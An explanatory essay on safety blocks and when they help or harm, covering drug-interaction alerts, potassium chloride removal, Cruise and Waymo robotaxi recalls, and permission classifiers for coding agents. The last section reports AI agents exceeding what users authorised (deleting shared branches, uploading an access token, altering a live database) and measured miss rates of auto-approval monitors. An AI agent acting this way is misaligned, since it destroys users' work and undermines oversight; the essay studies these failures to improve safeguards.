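Changed orders do not guarantee healthier patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts modestly changed prescribing but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted. The odds ratio was 0.86 (confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34), so the data are consistent with a substantial benefit or some harm.

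Bell and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion. They reviewed 69 studies of many kinds of alert, and 84% of the studies reported better prescribing. The figure was 62% among randomised trials and 89% among the other studies. Most of the studies also failed the reviewers' quality criteria. The randomised results are the safer guide, and they suggest that alerts often improve prescribing, but less reliably than the overall figure indicates.

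### Alerts that use more information about the patient

The Philadelphia block already depended on which other drug the patient was taking. To avoid the delays, it would also have had to account for how urgently the patient needed each drug. Later researchers have tried to make alerts more selective.

Alerts can be tailored to the type of ward. In a 2024 trial with 9,887 intensive-care patients, Bakker and colleagues limited the warnings to combinations that pose a high risk in intensive care. Staff gave 12% fewer high-risk combinations, according to AHRQ PSNet's *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (2024). Staff also monitored more of the remaining combinations appropriately, and patients spent less time in intensive care. Monitoring is an alternative to blocking a combination or ignoring its danger, because a patient who needs both drugs can have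 them while staff watch for harm.

Another approach is to use the individual patient's data. In *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, Smith, Lanham and colleagues report a pilot trial run at the University of Michigan from August 2022 to April 2023. Their software checked prescriptions for two newer blood thinners against the reason for treatment, the patient's kidney function and other drugs. It issued alerts on 243 occasions, and clinicians changed the prescription on 83 of them (34.2%). Both groups in the trial received alerts, so the trial can't show how many of these prescriptions clinicians would have corrected anyway.

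In 172 of the 243 cases, the dose of blood thinner was too low, which leaves the patient at risk of a stroke. A hospital that wrote its rules only from records of bleeding would try to prevent high doses and miss most of these errors.

Sixteen of the alerts (6.6%) were false because the software could not read part of the prescription. For example, a doctor might select a tablet strength from a menu but type "take a half-tablet twice daily" as free text, and the software would then use the wrong dose. The 6.6% is a share of alerts, not of correct prescriptions, so it is not the false positive rate. The same problem could also make the software miss a wrong dose, and checking only the alerts that appeared would not show how often this happened.

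### The removal of potassium chloride from wards

Safety experts often cite a much simpler ban, on keeping concentrated potassium chloride in hospital wards, as a success. Hospitals give the drug, well diluted, to patients who are short of potassium. An undiluted injection can stop the heart, and staff sometimes mistook vials of the concentrate for salt water or another drug. *Keep close tabs on your KCl*, an article for hospital staff, put accidental deaths from potassium chloride in the United States at five to ten a year. It recommended keeping the concentrate out of wards that lacked appropriate safeguards.

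In July 2002, the safety agency for hospitals in England and Wales told hospitals to remove the concentrate from routine ward stock by the end of October. BBC News reported that three patients had died over a six-month period. *High risk medication alert* (2003), from the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, quotes the American surgeon Lucian Leape, who called removal a "forcing function", a procedure that makes a certain type of error impossible.

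Deaths appear to have fallen. *Asking These Questions Can Save a Life!* describes an accidental death from an injection of the concentrate, the first reported in the US in 14 years. At the earlier rate, 70 to 140 people would have died in that time. Some deaths may have gone unreported. Besides the removal, manufacturers were also changing the colour and shape of the containers, according to NPS MedicineWise's *High risk medication alert*. But a drop this large suggests that the measures together worked.

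The ban may have caused little disruption because wards had a substitute. Hospitals can buy potassium chloride already diluted in infusion bags, or have their pharmacy prepare it. Brauer and Rendell-Baker (1990), in *Potassium, Epi Removed to Prevent Accidental Misuse*, describe how their hospital withdrew vials of the concentrate after a patient's death. They could think of no situation on a ward or in an operating theatre where staff would need it "at a moment's notice", and their pharmacy prepared infusions around the clock.

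If the ban caused little trouble because a substitute was available, it should cause more where the substitute is inadequate. Official guidance is consistent with this. ISMP Canada, a medication safety organisation, tells hospitals to stock enough of the diluted bags when they remove the concentrate. It allows critical-care units that must have the concentrate to keep it in a locked cupboard or require two people to sign it out. In 2004, a British minister told Parliament that some procedures, such as heart bypass surgery, require the concentrate (Hansard (2004)).

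This pattern reflects what the rule-writers expected and doesn't measure what happened to patients. A direct test would take hospitals that removed the vials and compare those that had a ready supply of diluted bags with those that didn't, counting delayed treatments as well as deaths.

The type of error also matters. A nurse who picks up potassium chloride instead of salt water doesn't want potassium chloride, so removing the vial takes away nothing the nurse needs. But a doctor who orders warfarin with the antibiotic may have chosen both deliberately. Wards can manage without the vials because they have a substitute, and removing the vials prevents the injections because those were mix-ups. Strom's own example of a good use for a hard stop was to keep doctors from prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, to pregnant women, whose acne treatment can usually wait.

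The ban on ward stock does not cover every route to the same accident. The US death after 14 years happened during an emergency in intensive care. Staff brought a vial from the pharmacy to the patient's room, and someone injected it undiluted. ISMP Canada's *Change Management in Response to Preventable Tragedies* (2019) describes the deaths of two children. In one case, staff flushed a drip line with concentrated potassium phosphate, a different product. In the other, a preparation error resulted in ten times the required amount of potassium chloride.

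The substitute can also cause confusion. One manufacturer sold the concentrate in plastic infusion bags, which staff could mistake for the diluted product. NCC MERP's *Potassium chloride for injection concentrate in Excel plastic bags*, a warning from a US medication safety council, advises staff to scan every premixed bag that is out of its shipping carton before using it.

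## Robotaxis: when to stop and when to move

When prescribing software blocks an order, the doctor can phone a pharmacist, but a robotaxi (a driverless taxi) often has only seconds to decide whether to stop or move. Either choice can hurt someone. A stopped car can delay an ambulance or be hit by other vehicles, even though stopping seems the safer default.

Two American operators, Cruise (owned by General Motors) and Waymo (owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company), have recalled their driving software because cars moved when they should have stayed still or drove where they should not have. These recalls change the software or limit where the cars may drive, so no car has to visit a workshop. The companies describe the faults in reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. These are the companies' own accounts, but they often include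 the circumstances in which the car acted, which public incident databases tend to omit.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard and steered right, but still hit her. It stopped, then moved again to pull over, with the woman underneath. According to the Anchorage Daily News, it dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at 7 mph (11 km/h). The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, said this had probably made her injuries worse.

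The car was following a state-conditioned rule. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose between pulling over and staying still after a collision based on who else was involved, where the impact was, and how severe it seemed. The software misclassified this collision as a side impact and commanded the car to pull over. As with the Airbus at Warsaw, the rule used a relevant fact that the machine had determined incorrectly.

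The footage that Cruise first showed to journalists and the DMV also left out the pull-over. It showed the robotaxi stopping on contact, and the DMV revealed the second movement several weeks later. Anyone writing a rule from the first footage would have tried to prevent the impact and overlooked the dragging.

Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving data and running simulations to estimate how often the fault might recur. It found that a collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. Over that distance, a fleet with the same fault would have between one and ten such collisions on average.

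A fault this rare is hard to test on the road. If it occurs at a rate of r per mile, the probability of seeing no case in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. To show with 95% confidence that an update had brought the rate below one in 10 million miles, Cruise would have needed about 30 million miles without a recurrence, or about 300 million for a rate below one in 100 million. Developers therefore have to rely on simulations, which can reveal the fault only if someone thinks to include a person lying in front of the car.

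Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and updated the part that detects and classifies collisions. Cruise said that with the update, the car would have stayed still on 2 October.

### Why not forbid all movement after a collision?

A ban on moving after any collision would have prevented the dragging. It would also have kept a robotaxi with a minor scrape in a fast lane, where another vehicle might hit it. In many cases, Cruise's cars pulled over after a collision to reduce such risks and disruption. The Japanese order to stop at once had the same flaw as a general ban, and it held a burning train in the Hokuriku Tunnel.

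The decision depends mainly on whether anyone is under or against the car, and whether passing traffic endangers the people in and around it. If it is unclear whether anyone is there, moving could crush a person, while staying still for a minute usually causes only delay. It therefore makes sense to require good evidence that the space is clear before the car moves, and to have a remote worker check the cameras if the evidence is poor. On a dark freeway, however, waiting a minute may also be dangerous.

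A narrower ban, on moving after hitting a pedestrian, would have far fewer drawbacks than a general ban on moving. But it would work only if the software recognised that the car had hit a pedestrian, and Cruise found that the fault could arise when the person was low on the ground.

Cruise does not say how many of its cars' collisions called for pulling over, so its report cannot show how much harm a general ban on pulling over would have done. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the regulator's investigation, covers 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians. Five ended in a collision, and three of those caused injuries. The reports include many cases in which a car avoided a pedestrian, but five collisions are too few to show what a car should do after hitting one.

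### Passing a stopped school bus

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm (a folding sign on its side) is extended, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's software also had a rule against impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The two rules conflict when a car waiting for a school bus appears to be blocking it.

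Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or began to stop for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The software had calculated that the car might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and it prioritized getting out of the way.

The rule about priority vehicles existed before the fault. The cars began to behave this way after a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software then wrongly classified cars waiting for school buses as being in the way. A rule can therefore start to fail when engineers change how the system estimates the state, even if nobody rewrites the rule. Whenever engineers change an estimate, they need to retest the rules that depend on it.

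The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found it through its own monitoring. The company knew of 12 citations related to the fault but no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December.

The remedy ranked staying stopped for the school bus above moving out of another vehicle's way. Waymo's wording makes no exception for an ambulance stuck behind the robotaxi. That is probably the right choice, since a school bus usually moves off soon and a child could step into the road at any moment. The robotaxi can still move out of the way in other situations.

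The update did not end the violations. Government Technology quotes a complaint from Austin's school district that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended". One car had driven past a stopped bus moments after a student crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether Waymo's software fix had worked, according to *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its* (The Machine Record). Reuters reported that most of the violations took place after the update, in *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026).

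The update may have reduced violations even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished updating its cars, and the inquiry came almost a year later. At a constant rate, about 85% of violations would have come after the update, or somewhat fewer allowing for school holidays, so a bare majority would mean that the rate had dropped considerably. Cars were still passing buses after the update, either because the new ranking sometimes failed or for another reason, such as not recognising the stop arm.

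### Driving into closed freeway lanes

Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones also involved two competing rules, to avoid hazards on the freeway and to keep out of lanes closed for construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles that could enter construction zones and drive through them at speed. It gives two possible causes: the software put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or it failed to recognise the zone.

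Waymo reviewed six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which its cars didn't recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The company does not say which hazards the cars were avoiding.

The remedy gave construction zones more priority over other freeway hazards and helped the software recognise them better. The cars also slow down when they detect a possible construction zone. This is useful when the car is unsure, because slowing down does little harm if there is no construction and gives everyone more time if there is.

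Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that has already entered a zone. A rule to stay out no longer helps at that point. The car may have to keep moving to leave, and the safest way out depends on where the workers and machines are.

A complete ban on entering closed lanes could also cause harm. A car might need to swerve into an empty closed lane to avoid a crash, or police might direct traffic through one. Waymo's remedy changes the software's priorities, but its description does not state that construction zones always come first, so the remedy may allow for such cases. The recall report does not explain how the software weighs these priorities.

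Waymo cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) lists at least eight cases between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three more cars entered lanes marked off with cones. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), citing the recall documents, dates these three entries to 9 November, but *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) dates them to 5 November, before the update. The recall documents are the better source, and they indicate that the update was not enough. Waymo said none of these events caused a collision or injury.

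At about the same time, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass police who were running a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* that in a traffic break, police cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, for example while workers clear debris ahead. Passing a slow vehicle is an ordinary manoeuvre, but here it could have taken the robotaxi onto a stretch of road that people ahead believed was empty. The car drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

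In November 2026, Waymo issued two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes. The other concerned officers directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer from view. According to Rivers, the main problem was that cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals. A rule that uses only what the sensors currently detect may drop an instruction as soon as a van passes in front of the officer. The software has to keep the instruction in memory until the officer gives another or the situation has clearly changed. Waymo finished updating the cars for this fault on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

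### Harm from stopped robotaxis

All these recalls concern cars that moved when they should not have, or went where they should not have gone. *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Ambulance in Austin, Raising Safety Concerns*, an entry in a database from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes the opposite harm, in which a Waymo car blocked an ambulance during an emergency response, apparently to a mass shooting. The entry is an AI-generated summary of news coverage, and it doesn't cover why the car was in the way, how long the delay lasted, or whether a patient suffered from it.

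On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that they may proceed. During the power cut, so many cars sent requests at once that they had to wait for answers.

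Asking a person what to do in an unclear situation is sensible when requests are rare, but a power cut confuses many cars at once. As an invented example, suppose 20 workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they answer 40 a minute. If 100 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request waits about 15 minutes. By then the stopped cars may be more dangerous than the dead traffic lights.

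Such a system needs a safe response for when nobody answers. At a quiet junction, the car could treat the dead light as a four-way stop and proceed slowly. If it can't do that safely, it could leave the lane and park. It would also help to tell the cars when the whole district has lost power, so they can rule out a sensor error when they detect a dead light.

Harm from stopping is also less likely to be officially recorded. Cruise reported its collision under a federal order on crash reporting, which doesn't cover a car that delays an ambulance without crashing. The shortage of documented delays is therefore weak evidence that delays are rare or harmless.

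Waymo's flooding recall shows how hard the choice can be. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) acknowledges that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but slowed down and kept going. Better detection alone would therefore not have been enough. Entering deep water can make a car lose control, but stopping abruptly on a fast road can cause a rear-end crash. The report does not say whether the risk of a rear-end crash was why the software slowed the car instead of stopping it.

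### Temporary bans while the software improves

On the day of the flood, before it had a better rule for deep water, Waymo restricted its cars' use of faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It did this through weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

This temporary ban depends on the state, but its condition is cruder than the presence of deep water, so it keeps cars off some roads that turn out to be dry. In return, nobody has to trust the car to judge water depth at 40 mph, and the operator can apply the ban before the car reaches the road.

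Waymo has also suspended driverless freeway trips, and Cruise suspended its whole driverless service after the 2023 collision.

| Temporary ban | Start | What ended or replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise: all driverless driving | 26 October 2023 | Cruise had a software remedy by 2 November 2023, but later closed without restarting the service |
| Waymo: faster roads with a high risk of flooding | 20 April 2026 | In May 2026 the restrictions were still an interim remedy, with a final one in development |
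| Waymo: freeways | 19 May 2026 | Waymo began to lift it on 25 June 2026, after starting a software update on 16 June |
| California DMV: Waymo on the state's freeways | 11 November 2026 | Still in force at the end of November 2026 |
| Waymo: freeways in all its markets | By 18 November 2026 | Still in force at the end of November 2026, with no final remedy |

Waymo had also restricted freeway driving in April, after the events in Phoenix, until it improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them. It began to lift the May freeway ban after 37 days. For the flooding restrictions, NHTSA wrote in May that Waymo had supplied only an interim remedy and would have to file an amended report describing the final one.

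The freeway bans caused fairly little disruption because the cars could use city streets instead. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* notes that trips avoiding freeways could take longer. Like diluted potassium chloride on a hospital ward, city streets were an imperfect substitute. They have more pedestrians and junctions than freeways, so diverting traffic onto them may also change the number of collisions. The recall reports do not compare the risks of driving on freeways and on city streets.

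A temporary ban also needs a condition for ending it. In May, Waymo's condition was that it identify and address the causes, and the company itself judged when it had done so. By October, cars were entering closed lanes again. The DMV referred to the earlier restrictions and corrections when it imposed its own ban, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. This time, the DMV will decide when the cars may return. Potter reports that the agency wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and that it has set no date.

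The June update may have prevented many entries, even though too many still occurred after it. Waymo had seven entries in a single day in May and 11 over 40 days in October and November. The recall reports give neither the miles driven nor the number of construction zones the cars passed, so these counts can't establish whether the update made a difference.

Waymo continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. This avoids the hot stove effect because each approach to a closed lane tests the new software, and the specialist can take over if the car heads into the lane.

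Closed-lane entries, unlike the fault behind the Cruise collision, are common enough to measure this way. There were eleven in 40 days, or one every 3.6 days. If test cars met as many closed lanes as the full fleet had, about 11 days without an entry would show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. If they met a tenth as many, it would take about 110 days. In practice the test would have to run longer, because entries come in clusters, such as the three on 9 November, and because the DMV wants reliable performance, not just some improvement. Waymo can shorten the test by deliberately sending cars through construction zones.

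## Permission rules in coding agents

Many permission rules for coding agents use only the text of the command the agent is about to run. That is much less information than a rule for stopping a robotaxi uses, because the car's software first has to estimate what is around the car.

### Deny, ask and allow rules

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. When its language model proposes an action, such as a shell command (a line of text that tells the computer to run a program), the surrounding software checks it against three kinds of rule. According to Anthropic's documentation, a deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule makes the software ask the user, and an allow rule lets the action run without asking. The software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches.

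A more specific rule gets no priority. Suppose a company denies every command that begins with `aws`, the program for controlling Amazon's cloud services, but allows `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files. The deny rule matches first, so the agent can't list the files. Because an allow rule can't make an exception to a deny rule, the deny rules form an action blocklist in the strict sense.

Deny rules can also let harmful actions through. They match the text the agent writes, not everything a program can do. Anthropic warns that a deny rule for a shell command is not a security boundary around the program it names. For a firm limit, it recommends a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and network addresses a command can reach.

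### What the text of a command leaves out

The command `rm -rf build` deletes the `build` directory and everything in it. The developer can regenerate the files if they are all compiler output, but if a colleague has stored the only copy of some results there, those results are lost.

The command `git reset --hard` returns a project's files to the last version saved, or "committed", in git, the version-control system that most programmers use. If the agent has just broken the project, this may be the quickest repair. But if the user has spent the morning on changes and has not yet committed them, the command discards that work. A developer who had lost work this way might well block the command, and the agent then couldn't use it to recover the next time it broke something.

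Even a careful reader sometimes cannot tell from a command what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and rebuilds the program. The files it deletes depend on instructions stored in the project. In one of the paper's two example projects it deletes only build files, and in the other it deletes the source code and the project's history.

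The researchers built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. TS-Guard, a safety model, blocked the command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and 8.8% of the safe twins. A stricter AI approver that used the whole conversation blocked far more of the harmful commands, but also 61.8% of the safe twins. Because the twins' text is identical by design, the test does not measure how often such tools occur in practice, but it does show that making a text-based check stricter does not help it distinguish harmful commands from safe ones.

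### From an incident log to a classifier

Anthropic logs incidents in which its agents misbehaved, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives several examples. One agent was asked to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a project, and deleted branches on the shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a live database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to agents trying to help but doing more than the user intended.

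A blocklist based on this log would forbid agents to delete remote branches. Anthropic instead used the log to design auto mode, in which a second language model, the classifier, takes over most approvals from the user. As first released, auto mode handled actions in three tiers:

1. Tools that only read or search run without review, and so do actions that the user's own allow rules cover.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because the user can inspect them through version control.
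3. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

Auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to let the agent run almost any code, because under those rules the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier.

The classifier compares an action with more than twenty default block rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. It then looks for an allow exception, such as one for installing a software package that the project already lists. Finally, it checks whether the user authorised this particular action. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them.

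Anthropic explains that auto mode would block the deletion in the old-branches incident because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user might have meant only the branches on their own computer. The decision depends on these circumstances, so the agent can still delete branches that the user names.

### Error rates of the two stages

The classifier works in two stages. The first is instructed to block when in doubt and gives a single yes-or-no answer. The second reasons step by step, but only about actions the first stage flagged, so it can allow a flagged action but cannot catch one that the first stage missed. Anthropic tested both stages on three datasets.

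| Dataset | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage avoids about 810 wrong blocks in 10,000 actions. If there were also ten dangerous actions, it would let through about one more of them than the first stage alone. That is worthwhile unless the one dangerous action does more harm than about 800 needless interruptions, as it might if the agent were working on a live database.

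The 17% is uncertain because it represents only about nine actions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the dataset leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The 0.4% comes from ordinary work at one company. As in the worked example with rare recoveries, the rate could be low overall but much higher for the few actions that repair a damaged project.

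In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of changes) does not authorise a force push, which overwrites a branch's shared history.

### Why the classifier needs the user's request

Anthropic designed the classifier to read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (the commands and other actions it proposes). Anthropic left out the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to a bad decision, and tool outputs, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker.

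Anthropic also tried a version of the classifier that received only the tool calls. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for. A command to delete a branch looks the same whether the user requested it or the agent guessed, so a classifier that doesn't receive the user's request has to treat both cases alike.

If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, a classifier that does not see tool output cannot determine whether the agent found the ID in a list or invented it. Anthropic accepted this limitation to protect against planted instructions.

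### Adding facts about the project

Anthropic later gave the classifier more information about the state of the project. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code runs `git status` before a command that could discard uncommitted work and reports to the classifier whether the project has any. Before a push, which uploads changes to another copy of the project, it checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. A push that is routine for a private repository may leak code if the repository is public.

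Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, lists many rules that depend on what the user said or what the agent did earlier in the session.

| Action | Default rule blocks it when | Rule does not apply when |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the content of the latest commit | The commit predates the session, or is already on the server | The agent made the commit in this session and has not pushed it |
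| Deleting jobs on a shared cluster | The command reaches beyond the job the user named | The agent created those exact jobs in this session |
| Force-deleting a directory given as a variable | The classifier cannot work out which directory the variable stands for | The command spells out the path |
| Force push | The user has not named the branch | The user asked for a force push of that branch |

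By default, `git status` leaves out files that git is configured to ignore, such as local data and settings. If it lists no changes, that is good evidence that `git reset --hard` will discard nothing, but weaker evidence that deleting a whole directory is safe, because the deletion also removes the ignored files.

Some evidence suggests more context helps. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, including the git status and whether a repository was public, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic does not report whether the new version also wrongly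 blocked more actions, so the classifier may also have become stricter.

Caper, a system by Wu and colleagues, goes further by running the command in an isolated container and reporting the changed files and attempted network connections to an AI approver. If the approver blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state. On the paired tasks, it blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands and 1.0% of their safe twins. When the same approver model had to predict the effects from the command and the files it referred to, it still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Most of the reduction in wrong blocks therefore came from observing the effects.

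The researchers also ran Caper inside Claude Code in place of the built-in classifier, using the same models for both. On 682 tasks from another benchmark, SABER, the share that ended in harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. The method works only for effects that stay inside the container. Resetting a local copy can't recall an email or restore a record on a remote server, so Caper switches off network access while it tests a command. A tool may also behave differently the next time it runs.

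### Hard denies and what follows a block

Anthropic ranks the rules for auto mode's classifier in four levels. Hard denies are absolute and block an action whatever the user says. Soft denies block an action by default, but allow exceptions override them, and so does a user's explicit request for the exact action.

The built-in hard deny covers sending private data or secrets to outside parties. An outright ban is easier to justify here than for `git reset`, because nobody can undo a leak and an agent seldom needs to send such data to repair a project. A user with a legitimate reason to send it can still leave auto mode or run the command personally.

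Organisations can add hard denies or use ordinary deny rules, which apply before the classifier. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, deny the most dangerous commands outright, including recursive deletes, which remove a directory and everything in it. Agents may manage by deleting single files instead, but the article does not cover how often the ban hinders their work.

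A deny rule is also more durable than an instruction given in conversation. If a user tells the agent "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction. But Claude Code shortens long conversations, which may remove the message and the restriction with it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule when the user needs a guarantee.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends testing that such boundaries block the forbidden change under ordinary access, and that elevated access allows the one permitted action while still blocking similar destructive ones. A developer who tests only the block may discover during an emergency that the recovery operation does not work.

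After the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer method and not to work around the block, then continues. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user can also approve a blocked action, unless a hard deny covers it. In an unattended run there is usually nobody to ask, so the action stays blocked and the agent carries on without it.

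Wrong blocks do much less harm when the agent can continue after them. If 0.4% of harmless actions are wrongly blocked and the errors are independent, a session with 200 harmless actions has about a 55% chance of at least one wrong block. Long tasks would often fail if each block ended the session. Anthropic reports that the agent usually finds another way. If the blocked action is the only repair, however, the project could stay broken until morning in an overnight run.

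### Frequent prompts and careless approval

Auto mode replaced a system in which Claude Code asked for approval before every file change and shell command, unless the user had changed the settings. Users approved 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic. They rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for whole tasks. This difference is weak evidence that users read plans more carefully, because most commands are harmless and users may reject a plan simply because they want something different.

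A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks disabled, and 62% of users had either disabled the checks at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about certain shell commands. These users also lost protection in cases where a check was warranted.

An experiment commissioned by Anthropic provides better evidence of careless approval. A research company gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

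| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester allowed it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier caught 937 (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with frequent prompts wearing down attention, although the testers who got through that many prompts may have been hastier from the start.

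The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, so 13.6% may understate the rate in real work. The experiment also measured only one kind of error. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, whereas a person who approves everything blocks none. Even so, the gap is large enough that routine prompts are unlikely to protect users better than the classifier does.

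Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen differently for risky work.

Manual approval may still be worthwhile when prompts are few and the stakes are high. Anthropic recommends it for important changes to live infrastructure. An engineer at Gusto, a payroll and benefits software company, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode for such work and checks each action by hand.

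### Codex auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies first on a sandbox. By default, the agent can read files, edit files in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it has no network access. Anything beyond these limits needs approval. In auto-review mode, a second agent, the reviewer, decides whether to approve an action, instead of the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the process with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. Manual approval would have interrupted users for each of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

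Codex and Claude Code handle denials similarly. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that after a denial, the agent must find a substantially safer method or ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent's work after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks the retry and can still refuse it.

The reviewer receives more evidence than Anthropic's classifier. It gets tool outputs, so it may be able to tell where a job number came from, and it can run read-only checks. But it reviews only actions that cross the sandbox's boundary, so a command that deletes the only copy of someone's work inside the permitted folder normally runs without review. The sandbox limits how far the damage can spread, but it treats valuable and disposable files in that folder alike.

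In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox and denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. The researchers compared its approvals with requests that users had approved, so if users approve prompts carelessly, the reviewer may have been right to deny some of the other 0.9% of real requests.

### The AmPermBench stress test

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), by Ji, Li and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, reports much higher error rates for Claude Code's auto mode. The researchers wrote 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, clean up files or delete branches. Each request had a clear goal but was deliberately vague about which targets the agent could touch or how risky the action was. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of the unauthorised ones.

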